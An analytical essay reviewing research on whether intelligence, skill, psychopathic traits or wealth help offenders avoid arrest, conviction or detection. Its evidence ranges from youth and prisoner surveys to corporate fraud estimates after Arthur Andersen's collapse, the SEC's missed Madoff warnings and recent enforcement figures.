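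*Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* leaves the same ambiguity. It found that young people with higher estimated IQs were less likely to be rearrested for felonies over five years. The paper suggests that intelligence may protect against risky decisions or reduce the chance of being caught in risky situations, and the data fit either explanation.

### Prisoners and psychopathic traits in Germany

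Etzler, Rettenberger and Rohrmann (2023) looked at conviction instead of arrest in *A Moderated Mediation Analysis to Further Examine the Role of Verbal Intelligence*. They questioned 305 people, 172 of them inmates of German prisons. In their model, psychopathic traits such as manipulativeness and lack of empathy lead to antisocial behaviour, which leads to conviction. The link between antisocial behaviour and conviction was weaker for people with higher verbal intelligence, and the researchers concluded that these people were more likely to evade detection.

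The conclusion is stronger than Etzler and colleagues' data on convictions can support. Someone without a conviction may have escaped detection, or the police may have arrested them and the prosecutor dropped the case.

A bigger worry is that the sample, like those in prison studies, may be unrepresentative. Prisoners made up 56% of it, far more than in any random sample. Oversampling prisoners is a sensible way to get enough offenders into a study, but the result then depends on who the other 133 people were. If they were more educated than offenders outside prison usually are, as volunteers for psychological research often are, the unconvicted offenders among them would seem more intelligent even if intelligence had not helped them avoid conviction.

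If the advantage is real, it seems to come from verbal ability, not personality. *Psychopathic Personality Traits and the Successful Criminal* (Boccio and Beaver, 2018) found in Add Health data that psychopathic traits gave people no general advantage in avoiding arrest.

### Offenders with very high IQs

Few ordinary surveys contain enough exceptionally intelligent people to study them separately. *High-IQ Crime*, a set of slides for a talk by the criminologist J. C. Oleson, describes a postal questionnaire that asked 465 people with IQs of at least 130 about 72 offences, from drug use to homicide. They reported whether they had committed each offence, how often, and whether it had led to arrest or conviction. Their average IQ was 148.7, and they came from a society that admits only the top 0.1% of scorers, from elite universities and from prisons in Britain and the United States. The control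 group was 756 students on a distance-learning course, with an average IQ of 115.4.

The high-IQ group was more likely to admit to 50 of the 72 offences. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, looked more closely at the eight they classed as violent, which include robbery, serious assault and homicide but also carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide. More of the high-IQ group had committed these offences, and had done so more often. They also reported more arrests than the controls, but fewer convictions.

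If a group offends more and is arrested more, its higher number of arrests doesn't show whether it is better at evading arrest. If the high-IQ group committed twice as many offences and had 1.5 times as many arrests, its risk of arrest per offence would be a quarter lower, but with 1.5 times the offences and twice the arrests, the risk would be a third higher. The court results are easier to interpret, because a group with more arrests and fewer convictions must have fewer convictions per arrest, however much it offended. Taken at face value, the results suggest that very intelligent people were not obviously better at avoiding arrest but did better once a case had begun.

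There are good reasons to doubt it. People who have committed more crimes may be more likely to complete a long questionnaire about them. If 100 of 1,000 people sent the questionnaire had committed a violent offence, and 60% of them replied but only 30% of the others did, offenders would make up 18% of the replies instead of 10%. The controls may have had different motives for answering. Oleson also included prisoners in the high-IQ group but not in the control group, which would raise the high-IQ group's rates of offending and arrest whatever the effect of intelligence.

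Including prisoners, the study's most obvious bias, should have raised convictions too. The lower conviction figure is the more interesting result because it goes against that bias. Other differences could still explain it. The students from elite universities may have had families who could pay for good lawyers. The mix of offences also matters, since an arrest for making a threat is less likely to end in conviction than an arrest for robbery.

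Oleson collected the high-IQ group's answers in January 1997 and the controls' in March 2004. In the seven years between, laws, police practice and people's willingness to admit offences could all have changed, most plausibly for weapons and explosives after the attacks of September 2001. The study can't separate any such change from the effect of IQ. The questionnaires also asked about lifetime offences, arrests and convictions, so a difference in age between the groups would also affect the comparison.

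Some of the results for rarer offences may depend on a few people's answers. Among offenders, those with higher IQs reported more robberies, homicides and kidnappings over their lifetimes. Very few people commit homicide or kidnapping, so the correlation could come from one prisoner with a long record, or from one member of a high-IQ society who claimed a dozen murders as a joke. Researchers have little chance of detecting a false answer like that in a postal questionnaire.

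The comparison is further limited because the students in the control group scored, on average, one standard deviation above the population mean. The study therefore compares exceptionally bright people with bright ones, who don't represent ordinary offenders, let alone the low scorers whom police catch most easily according to the differential detection hypothesis.

Oleson also interviewed 44 of the respondents. One, a management consultant who had lost his job, robbed his first bank at 43 after what he called a feasibility study. He had no criminal record and knew no criminals. Police caught him at the third bank, which he had already decided would be his last. He said the detectives told him that if they had missed him that day, they would probably never have caught him. He may well have been better at it than most robbers, but even with a 30% risk of being caught each time, a robber has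 only a 34% chance of getting through three robberies.

### How large the effect could be

Beaver and colleagues' coefficient for arrest can be compared with the Finnish ratio of 3.6 between the felony convictions of low-scoring and high-scoring men. On a conventional nine-point scale, the averages of the bottom three and top three categories are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Over that distance, the coefficient implies that low scorers are about 1.2 times as likely to have been arrested as high scorers who admit the same violence, or about 1.5 times as likely at the upper end of its range.

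Incarceration is closer to the Finnish outcome because it depends on both the police and the courts. The ratio for incarceration is about 1.3, or about 1.6 at the upper end of the range. If those figures applied in Finland, men with low scores would still have to offend between 2.2 and 2.7 times as often as men with high scores to produce the ratio of 3.6. This estimate is rough because the two countries' courts differ and Finnish felonies include much besides violence. But it would mean that uneven detection and punishment explain only a minor part of the gap in convictions.

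Every estimate here starts from what people admit, so the effect could be much larger, but only if intelligent offenders deceive interviewers about as well as they deceive the police. The Dunedin children, at 13, were perhaps the least likely to have done so, and among them the undetected delinquents did not score detectably higher than the detected ones.

The Add Health estimates divide the advantage almost evenly between avoiding arrest and avoiding incarceration after arrest. An extra standard deviation of verbal score lowers the chance of arrest by about 7% and the chance of incarceration after an arrest by about 8%, both in relative terms. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero on its own. Oleson and Chappell's results suggest a larger advantage in court, but the samples are too different to justify preferring those results. An advantage in court may also come from money rather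 than intelligence itself, since people with high scores tend to earn more.

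## Does skill at crime or at lying matter more than test intelligence?

A vocabulary test measures only indirectly the abilities that keep an offender out of prison. Patience, reliable partners and a convincing manner may help a drug dealer more than a large vocabulary. Criminologists who study these narrower abilities often use the term "cost avoidance" for how much crime a person commits relative to their arrests or time in custody. The simplest measure is offences per arrest.

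That ratio can vary a great deal by luck alone. Suppose 100 equally skilled men each commit 50 crimes, with a 5% risk of arrest each time. About eight of them will never be arrested, and about ten will be arrested five times or more. A researcher who interviewed them might look for a skill that explains why the eight avoided arrest, even though they were only lucky.

Kazemian and Le Blanc (2007), in *Differential Cost Avoidance and Successful Criminal Careers*, asked whether cost avoidance is random. They studied French Canadian men with court records and measured cost avoidance by combining three ratios: self-reported to official career length, the seriousness of self-reported to recorded offences, and time free to time locked up. Cost avoidance was particularly hard to predict at early ages, as it would be if short records are mostly noise. By the early thirties, the main predictors were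 substance use (especially drugs), accumulated debts and the use of violence. These predictors describe how a man lives and what crimes he commits more than how well he plans them.

### Experience, contacts and earnings

The most detailed test of criminal skill is *Only a matter of time?* (Ouellet and Bouchard, 2016), which used interviews with 172 inmates from prisons around Montreal who had committed crimes for money. Each man filled in a calendar showing what he did, what he earned and whether police arrested him in each month of the three years before his current imprisonment. Arrests occurred in 8% of the months in which the men were free and offending.

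Ouellet and Bouchard measured skill as earnings per crime, because they reasoned that each crime is a chance to get caught and a competent offender earns more from each one. The odds of arrest in a given month fell by about 21% for every 2.7-fold rise in earnings per crime (odds ratio 0.79). In a month one standard deviation above average, earnings per crime were about 16 times the average, which implies roughly half the odds of arrest, or a monthly risk of 4.4% instead of 8%. If those risks stayed constant for a year, the chance of at least one arrest would be 42% instead of 63%.

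That is a much bigger difference than the 11% reduction in the odds of arrest that Beaver and colleagues found per standard deviation of verbal score. The comparison is rough, since the first figure covers a month for a Quebec prisoner and the second covers lifetime risk among ordinary American men. It is also doubtful that earnings per crime measure skill at hiding. The organiser of a drug shipment earns more than the courier and runs less risk, regardless of how skilled either is. The men also reported a typical payment for each type of crime, so a better month may only mean that a man had switched to better-paid crimes.

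Other signs of capability did less. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of arrest.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio at first | After adjusting for jobs, type of crime and earnings per crime, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Larger criminal network (one unit on the study's scale) | 0.84 | 0.90 (not significant) |
| Having a mentor in crime | 0.71 | 0.90 (not significant) |
| High school diploma | 0.78 (not significant) | 0.88 (not significant) |
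| Each year of age | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each earlier imprisonment | 1.15 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Each further month of offending | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Experience did not visibly protect offenders from arrest. Older men did no better than younger ones, and those who had started offending earliest, and so had practised longest, had a slightly higher risk. The odds of arrest also rose by 4% to 5% with each month of activity, so about 14 more months of offending would cancel the advantage of that sixteenfold rise in earnings. Ouellet and Bouchard think the monthly increase is probably exaggerated, because everyone in the sample ended up in prison.

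They also describe work by Alfred Blumstein and colleagues in which frequent offenders had a lower risk of arrest per crime but more arrests overall. Practice could explain the lower risk, but so could reverse causation, since offenders who avoid arrest stay free to commit more crimes. Exaggeration could also explain it, since an offender who reports twice as many crimes as he committed halves his apparent risk per crime. Offenders' confidence that they will avoid arrest is no guide to their skill either. In research by Thomas Loughran and colleagues, young offenders who thought themselves less likely than others to be arrested were more likely to be.

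Contacts seem to help partly by getting people into safer kinds of crime. Men with larger networks did more "market" crime, such as selling drugs or stolen goods, where the other party is willing and so nobody calls the police. A man who committed only market crimes in a month had about 60% lower odds of arrest than one who committed only thefts, robberies and frauds. This difference reflects the choice of crime rather than skill at evading detection. Better-educated men also did more market crime and earned more per crime, so schooling may help in the same way. The adjusted estimates for contacts are too imprecise to rule out some further benefit. For having a mentor, they are consistent with anything from one-third lower odds of arrest to one-quarter higher.

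Who an offender's contacts are may matter more than how many there are. Bouchard and Nguyen (2010), in *Is It Who You Know, or How Many That Counts?*, surveyed 1,166 students, nearly all the high school pupils in a rural region of Quebec, and found 175 who had taken part in growing cannabis. Police had discovered the growing sites of 47 of them (27%) and had arrested 29 (17%). Very few of those who worked in adult networks were arrested. Belonging to a youth network raised the risk of arrest, and the risk was higher in larger youth networks. The adults may have had better judgement, or may have given teenagers jobs that kept them away when police came. With only 29 arrests across the kinds of network, the size of any such effect must be very uncertain, but the survey has the great advantage of including growers whom police never found.

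Impulsive criminals can do surprisingly well, even though planning should also help. Morselli and Tremblay (2004), in *Criminal Achievement, Offender Networks and the Benefits of Low Self-Control*, analysed 156 men from the same Quebec prison survey, measuring success by criminal earnings rather than by avoiding arrest. According to their French companion paper, *Délinquance, performance et capital social*, a man one standard deviation more impulsive than average earned about twice as much from crime, after adjustment for how many crimes he committed. The association was strongest among thieves and robbers (a standardised coefficient of 0.28, against 0.18 for the whole sample) and weak among men who sold illegal goods. Earnings were also about 29% higher for each extra contact who brought a man connections he did not already have.

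Selection bias could explain the link between impulsiveness and higher earnings. If careful high earners tend to stay out of prison, the careful men in prison will be disproportionately incompetent, and impulsiveness will look profitable. The finding may also be fragile. Ouellet and Bouchard, studying a somewhat different selection of men from the survey, found no significant link between self-control and earnings per crime. Before adjusting for the type of crime, they did find that a man one standard deviation more impulsive had about 24% higher odds of arrest, so impulsiveness may raise earnings and still make arrest more likely.

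### Do precautions work?

A more direct sign of skill is whether an offender takes steps to avoid leaving evidence, and many don't. Beauregard and Bouchard (2010), in *Cleaning Up Your Act*, studied 222 rapes by men later imprisoned in Canada and found that the offenders took precautions inconsistently, and less often when drunk or on drugs. *Is There an "Expert" Stranger Rapist?*, which covers 1,551 cases, found that offenders whose behaviour showed other signs of expertise took more precautions. Neither result shows that precautions work.

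Researchers need unsolved cases to find out whether precautions work. Beauregard and Martineau (2014), in *No body, no crime?*, compared 250 solved sexual homicides with 100 unsolved ones. Precautions did not seem to improve an offender's chance of escaping detection, though some behaviour at the scene may have delayed the discovery of the victim and therefore the arrest. *Body Recovery After the "First 48"* likewise found that certain offenders could delay discovery beyond the first 48 hours, when evidence is freshest. The evidence that precautions delay arrest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent it. In a 2015 Simon Fraser University article, *Dr. Eric Beauregard appointed Associate Editor*, Beauregard also said that some of these offenders escaped through luck rather than calculation.

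Australian figures look like even stronger evidence that precautions fail. McKinley and Ferguson (2021), in *The role of detection avoidance behaviour in solving Australian homicides*, found known precautions in 70.7% of 116 unsolved homicides in the state of Victoria and in 71.4% of 35 solved ones. Among cases with any known precautions, the solved ones had more of them, 2.4 on average against 1.4. (The paper prints 1.71 for the solved cases, but that average includes those with none.)

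These percentages count only known precautions. A trial brings out what the killer did, but in an unsolved case a precaution that worked perfectly may leave no trace. If investigators learned of all the precautions taken in solved cases, but missed them in a quarter of the unsolved cases where offenders took them, the true share among unsolved cases would be 94%, not 70.7%. McKinley and Ferguson also excluded 21 disappearances because nobody could establish that a homicide had occurred, and those may include the most successful concealments. Even without these problems, a sample with only 35 solved cases could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points. McKinley and Ferguson note that in the wider literature, cases with precautions are generally more likely to stay unsolved.

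Access to a victim can protect an offender even when technique does not. Lussier, Bouchard and Beauregard (2011), in *Patterns of criminal achievement in sexual offending*, found that men who specialised in sex crimes were the least detected. One type of successful offender relied on a conventional background and abused the same victim for a long time without detection.

### Psychopathic traits

In the Add Health survey, Boccio and Beaver found that psychopathic traits gave people no advantage in avoiding arrest, although popular accounts credit psychopaths with charm, nerve and a readiness to lie, which should help them evade investigators. People with strong psychopathic traits committed more crimes and reported more arrests.

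Aharoni and Kiehl (2013), in *Evading Justice*, found a different result among 307 prisoners. They asked about 24 kinds of crime in confidential interviews and defined success as the proportion of a person's crimes that had gone undetected. The most successful prisoners had moderate to high psychopathy scores, even after the researchers adjusted for the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

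Prolific offenders could score higher on this measure without being more skilled, because everyone in prison has had at least one crime detected. If each crime has a 10% chance of detection, prisoners who have committed two crimes will on average have escaped detection for 47% of them, compared with 89% for prisoners who have committed twenty. Since people with psychopathic traits commit more crimes, they would look more successful even if they were no harder to catch. Boccio and Beaver's survey did not draw its sample from prisoners, so it avoids this particular problem and is the better evidence.

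The best-known figures on "successful" psychopaths come from Widom (1977), *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths*. Widom advertised in a Boston counterculture newspaper for people with psychopathic traits, which the advertisement described, and studied the 23 men and 5 women who replied. Etzler and colleagues report that 64% (about 18 people) had been arrested at some time, but only 18% (about 5) had been convicted. The group was therefore not good at avoiding the police. If they had an advantage, it came after arrest, as it seemed to for Oleson and Chappell's high-IQ respondents.

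But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many other Bostonians with similar arrests escaped conviction. With only 28 people, the true rate behind the 18% could easily be anything from 8% to 36%. Salekin and colleagues also report that 42.8% of them had a history of institutionalisation.

Some psychopathic people may keep out of trouble for reasons unrelated to evasion. Dolan (2025), in *Some with psychopathic traits stay out of trouble*, describes research in which higher social status and close parental monitoring were associated with less offending among them. Charm is a more plausible aid to escaping detection. Dolan (2022), in *Charismatic people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to evade detection*, reports research suggesting that charisma may distinguish successful psychopathic people from unsuccessful ones.

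### Good liars and poor judges

Charm would help if investigators had to rely on a suspect's manner, because people are bad at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, pooled results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

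In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo asked whether some people are much better than others at detecting lies. Across 247 samples, judges hardly differed in ability after allowing for chance, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best scores were no better than luck would produce among so many judges. Liars differed more in how easily their lies were detected, and some people seemed honest whether or not they were lying. This general credibility affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals, including how trusting the judge was.

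In these experiments, the capability that matters is the speaker's, so an organisation would gain little by searching for someone gifted at detecting lies. But credibility is not quite the same as skill at lying, because honest people are also more likely to be believed if they have an open manner and less likely if they look shifty.

The experiments are a weak guide to investigations. In a typical experiment, the judge hears a stranger briefly and can't check anything. Suppose a detective thinks a suspect's story is as likely to be false as true, and then judges from manner alone that it is a lie. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, the chance that it is a lie rises only from 50% to 55%. A bank statement that contradicts the story would be much stronger evidence, and it would be just as damaging to a charming suspect. A real suspect also has to keep a story consistent over months without knowing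 what witnesses have said. The stakes differ too. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which is a problem for innocent suspects as well as guilty ones.

Credibility probably helps an offender most before an investigation begins. If a bookkeeper has a good explanation for a missing payment and her manager believes it, nobody asks the bank for its records. Once an auditor has those records, the bookkeeper's explanation has to match them.

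## How much corporate fraud is never found, and is sophistication the reason?

Outside auditors test large public companies' accounts against the underlying records every year, which should expose executives who rely on charm to deceive. Even so, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that only about a third of the frauds at large American companies come to light in normal times. The rest could be the work of unusually skilled executives, or of ordinary ones whom nobody examined closely.

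### What Arthur Andersen's collapse made visible

In October 2001 the energy company Enron disclosed an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also audited about a fifth of large listed companies. As Andersen collapsed, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud.

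Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Nobody had expected Andersen to fall, so the extra scrutiny of its former clients can't have deterred frauds that were already under way.

The method starts from an identity that holds for any group of companies:

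P(fraud and caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught | fraud)

The bar means "given". Only the left side is visible. But the identity holds for both groups of companies, so one version can be divided by the other:

P(fraud and caught, others) / P(fraud and caught, Andersen) = [P(fraud, others) / P(fraud, Andersen)] × [P(caught | fraud, others) / P(caught | fraud, Andersen)]

If fraud was equally common in both groups, the first bracket equals 1. If the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the denominator of the second bracket also equals 1. The right side is then the normal probability that a fraud at an ordinary company is caught, and the left side is a ratio of two published rates.

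The scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the ratio is an upper limit on the probability of detection. If the scrutiny exposed 80% of all frauds, the true probability is 80% of the ratio.

Dyck and colleagues used four definitions of fraud. The counts below are worked back from their published totals and ratios.

| What counts as fraud | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
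| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements (corrected accounts), leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in a shareholder class action | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting misconduct in an SEC enforcement release | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The last two ratios are probably too high. A class action can concern something that a new auditor would never find, as when shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenues depended on price fixing. SEC releases depend on the agency's willingness to bring a case. Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate on the first two measures, which gives 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Pooling all four gives 0.38.

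That best estimate is based much more on restatements than on fraud, because there were 168 restatements and only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. With so few frauds, the 0.29 on its own is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.73.

### From three frauds to ten

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 of every 100 large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that eventually came to light. If those are a third of the total, the total is

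3.4 / 0.33 ≈ 10 companies in every 100

The confidence interval for detection gives a range of 7 to 14. So for every three companies whose fraud was found, about seven more were committing undetected fraud.

This step takes a detection probability based mostly on restatements and applies it to securities fraud, a different kind of misconduct. Using the ratio from the class actions, 0.47, would give an estimate of about 7 companies in 100. Dyck and colleagues have a fair reason to prefer the lower ratio, because new auditors had little chance of exposing some of these frauds, but securities frauds and bad accounts may not stay hidden equally often.

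The same calculation for restatements (13.5% / 0.33) gives 41% of large companies misreporting in some way more serious than a clerical error. Dyck and colleagues warn against treating this as the rate of severe misreporting, because the data include inconsequential cases.

Even the 10% refers to alleged fraud. Legally, fraud requires a deliberate false or misleading statement about something important. The data can't establish that the statements were deliberate, because the companies settled before any verdict. Dyck was less careful in an interview with CFO Brew (2023), saying that at 10% of the firms "you're looking at today, there's an ongoing fraud". He left out "alleged" and applied an average from around 2000 to the companies of 2023.

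If a quarter of the settled claims in each group involved no fraud, the detection ratio would not change, but the 10% estimate would fall to under 8%. The error would be larger if the scrutiny itself produced false alarms. A new auditor who wants a clean start may insist on correcting borderline items that the old auditor had reasonably accepted. If 15 of the 51 restatements at former Andersen clients were of that sort, the ratio for restatements would rise from 0.34 to 0.48. Such false alarms would lead Dyck and colleagues to overstate hidden fraud, although they describe all their biases as leading them to understate it.

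### Were Andersen's clients ordinary companies?

The available figures are broadly consistent with the assumption that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies. Between 1998 and 2000, auditors exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies. Restatements were a little more common at Andersen's clients (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could be chance, and if it were real it would raise the ratio for restatements only from 0.34 to 0.40. Andersen's conviction over Enron is weak evidence that its clients committed more fraud, because it was for obstruction of justice and was unanimously overturned on appeal.

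Comparisons of caught frauds can't settle the matter, though. If Andersen had been a lax auditor, its clients would have had fewer frauds exposed before 2001 and more still hidden. Better evidence comes from scores that use a company's published figures to flag probable manipulation, whether or not anyone has exposed it. On one such score, 32% of Andersen's clients were above the warning level, compared with 41% of other companies.

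Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The ratios for restatements and SEC releases were close to 1, as expected if the two groups were alike. This also suggests that the scrutiny had not merely sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, since the other companies would then have caught up. The class-action ratio was 0.63, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1 but rests on 53 cases. If Andersen's clients were that much more prone to such suits, the detection estimate for class actions would rise from 0.47 to about 0.74.

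The smallest sample, frauds exposed by auditors, is sensitive to the choice of industries. Its ratio doubles to 0.59 when communications and transport companies are left out, while the ratio for restatements only moves to 0.36. The estimates also changed as the study developed. In a draft from nine years earlier, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), Dyck and colleagues estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud.

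It seems safe to say that a large share of corporate fraud went undetected around 2000. It is much less certain whether that share was half or three quarters.

### Estimates that rely on models

Sudden collapses of big auditors are rare, so other researchers have tried to infer hidden fraud from ordinary data. Wang (2013), as Dyck and colleagues describe it, used two linked equations, one for whether a company commits fraud and one for whether anyone catches it. Like arrest records, the data show only cases where both happened.

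To separate the chance that a company commits fraud from the chance that it is caught, a model needs a factor that affects only one of them. For example, a share price crash with outside causes might prompt an investigation without having caused the fraud that investigators find. Many factors affect both chances. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Securities Fraud*, found that large and institutional shareholders tend to discourage fraud but also make detection more likely, so a company with such owners might have more exposed frauds or fewer. Related models estimate that 10% to 15% of firms that had recently gone public committed fraud, and that 15% of companies committed accounting misconduct of the kind the SEC investigates. Both estimates are close to the Andersen estimate.

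Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, estimated a much lower detection probability of 13.91% over five years, or about 3% a year if the risk is constant. (GAAP is the set of accounting rules that American companies must follow.) The estimate comes from a model in which a chief executive can raise the share price by misstating earnings and weighs the gain against the risk of detection. Zakolyukina fitted the model to executives' pay, share prices and restatements from 2003 to 2010, choosing the parameter values that made the simulated companies most like the real ones.

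The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. A deliberate misstatement can be far too small for anyone to sue over, and small misstatements are presumably more common and easier to miss. The model's estimate also depends on what it assumes about executives. If executives misstate earnings because they are overconfident, a model that assumes they weigh the risks carefully may fit their behaviour by setting the chance of detection or the severity of punishment too low.

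The estimates also differ between versions of the study. Zakolyukina's earlier dissertation, *Measuring intentional manipulation*, estimated that about 63% of firms manipulated their accounts, with a 9% probability of detection. Dyck and colleagues cite 73% and 6% for the 2018 article. The Andersen estimate depends on fewer assumptions about how executives think, which is a good reason to trust it more, at least for the serious cases.

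### Well hidden, or never examined?

Suppose the scrutiny after Enron exposed 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients. Out of every 100 frauds, ordinary checks would catch about 27, the extra scrutiny another 53, and 20 would remain undetected.

Auditors and others found the 53 within about two years once they had a strong motive to look, so these frauds can't have been beyond auditors' reach. Some may have been clever enough to get past a complacent auditor. But the same numbers would appear if all the executives were equally skilled and only about a quarter of them happened to face thorough checks. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the frauds that ordinary checks exposed with those that surfaced only under pressure, to see whether the second group were more complex or involved more senior people. Dyck and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

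If some cases were better concealed than others, most of them are among the 20, about which the study has no information. The study therefore provides good evidence that overseers' effort matters, but hardly any about how much offenders' skill does.

The limited evidence on wealth does not suggest that the richest companies hide fraud best. The class-action ratio was 0.47 for large companies and 0.29 for small ones, even though large companies can afford better accountants and lawyers, which should help them hide fraud. Dyck and colleagues think lawyers are less likely to sue a small company because it has less money to pay them. The gap could easily be due to chance, and the other measures differed slightly in the opposite direction.

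The backdating of share options is a clearer case of fraud going undetected because offenders knew something that overseers didn't. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some companies backdated their executives' options to days when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Outsiders did not understand the practice until research by Lie in 2005, so there was little risk of detection, and more hours of the usual auditing might not have helped. Bebchuk and colleagues later estimated that at 12% of public companies, chief executives or directors had received options on the day of the month with the lowest share price, though some of that will have been luck.

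A very large fraud may also be a sign of a weak monitor. In the theoretical model in *Fraud Power Laws*, a manager doesn't know at first how good the monitor is. Each fraud that goes unnoticed makes the manager more confident that the monitor is ineffective, so the manager commits a bigger one next. In this model, more intense checking can increase fraud, because the manager finds out sooner that the checks don't work.

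### Madoff and the check that nobody completed

Bernard Madoff's investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It survived until Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed this multi-billion-dollar fraud, and he described repeated warnings rather than masterful concealment. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that from 1992 onwards the SEC had received six substantive complaints that should have raised doubts about whether Madoff was trading at all. A 2005 version of one complaint, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

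People had noticed Madoff's fraud and reported it, but it was missed at the next stage, investigation. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with his advisory business, and never confirmed with an independent party that the trades existed.

The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 examiners wanted records from the clearing house that would have held the shares, but got them from Madoff instead. In the mid-2000s one team drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' self-regulatory body but never sent it, reasoning that the data would take too long to review. A manager on another examination asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff claimed to clear there, and it replied that there had been no activity in the period. The manager did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.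 Later, enforcement staff learned that Madoff had no options positions on a date they had asked about, and did not pursue that either.

Madoff expected to be caught. According to Benefits Canada, he gave investigators his clearing-house account number in 2006 and was "astonished" that they didn't use it.

Madoff's lies weren't especially good. The examiners and the enforcement staff caught him in contradictions, then accepted his explanations. But he was a well-known figure in the industry who sat on SEC advisory committees, and the people questioning him were relatively inexperienced. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial connections had influenced the staff's work, or that senior officials had interfered with it.

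Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because warnings look obvious to an inquiry that starts from a confession. But private firms saw the same warning signs at the time and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand records. For a follow-up report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts repeated parts of the examinations and concluded that the right data would have exposed the scheme.

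The five inquiries more likely failed for a shared reason than through bad luck. If each had had a 50% chance of completing the check, independent of the others, all five would have failed only about 3% of the time. Kotz was considering reforms that included requiring examiners to verify a sample of trades with an outside party whenever someone alleges fraud, which suggests that the SEC had no such rule. Two of the examinations were open at once in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

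The failed inquiries also made things worse. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and some found this reassuring.

Madoff's case shows that a huge fraud can last for well over a decade without brilliant concealment, but we can't tell from one case how many other frauds last because they are brilliantly concealed. The case also wasn't chosen at random. Inspectors general write reports about ignored warnings, so a fraud that never prompted any would not get such a report.

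### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Andersen data are more than twenty years old and predate most of the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditing and company accounts. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of the undetected share based on a comparable event. Recent work has focused on why companies take the risk. Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, estimate that inflating profits makes it cheaper to raise money, and that the direct punishments for being caught are small by comparison.

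Official enforcement has fallen steeply. The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year to September 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). It also closed 1,095 matters without bringing an action. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026) describe the 456 actions as the lowest total in at least 20 years. The total fell again the following year, to 348, according to the SEC's annual results (2026).

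The fall is sharpest for the kind of company that Dyck and colleagues studied. In fiscal 2026 the SEC began 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, down from 56 the year before, according to a database that goes back to fiscal 2010 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). The 56 overstates the recent pace, because 93% of those actions came before the change of administration in January 2025, as NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* reports that accounting and auditing cases fell to 10 in 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years.

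The SEC's explanation is that it has shifted its focus from record-keeping violations to fraud, and that fraud cases often take two years or more (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). If so, the number of fraud cases should recover by about 2027. So far, only the proportion has changed as expected. Half of the public-company actions in fiscal 2026 involved allegations about a company's reporting and disclosure, up from 39%, but the number of such actions fell from about 22 (of 56) to 8 (of 16).

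These figures count cases brought, which happens after detection, and auditors, journalists and shareholders' lawyers can still expose a fraud the SEC doesn't pursue. But if companies commit as much fraud as they did in 2025, a 71% drop in actions means the chance of facing one has also dropped by 71%, for both skilled and clumsy executives.

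## Can tax evaders buy a lower chance of being caught?

Rich taxpayers can hide income without being clever themselves, because they can buy the expertise from accountants, lawyers and foreign banks. If that expertise works, rich evaders should be harder to catch than poorer ones. Tax records allow an unusually good test of this, because tax authorities audit some people at random. Nobody audits companies for fraud that way, so researchers estimating undetected corporate fraud had to wait for an event like Arthur Andersen's collapse.

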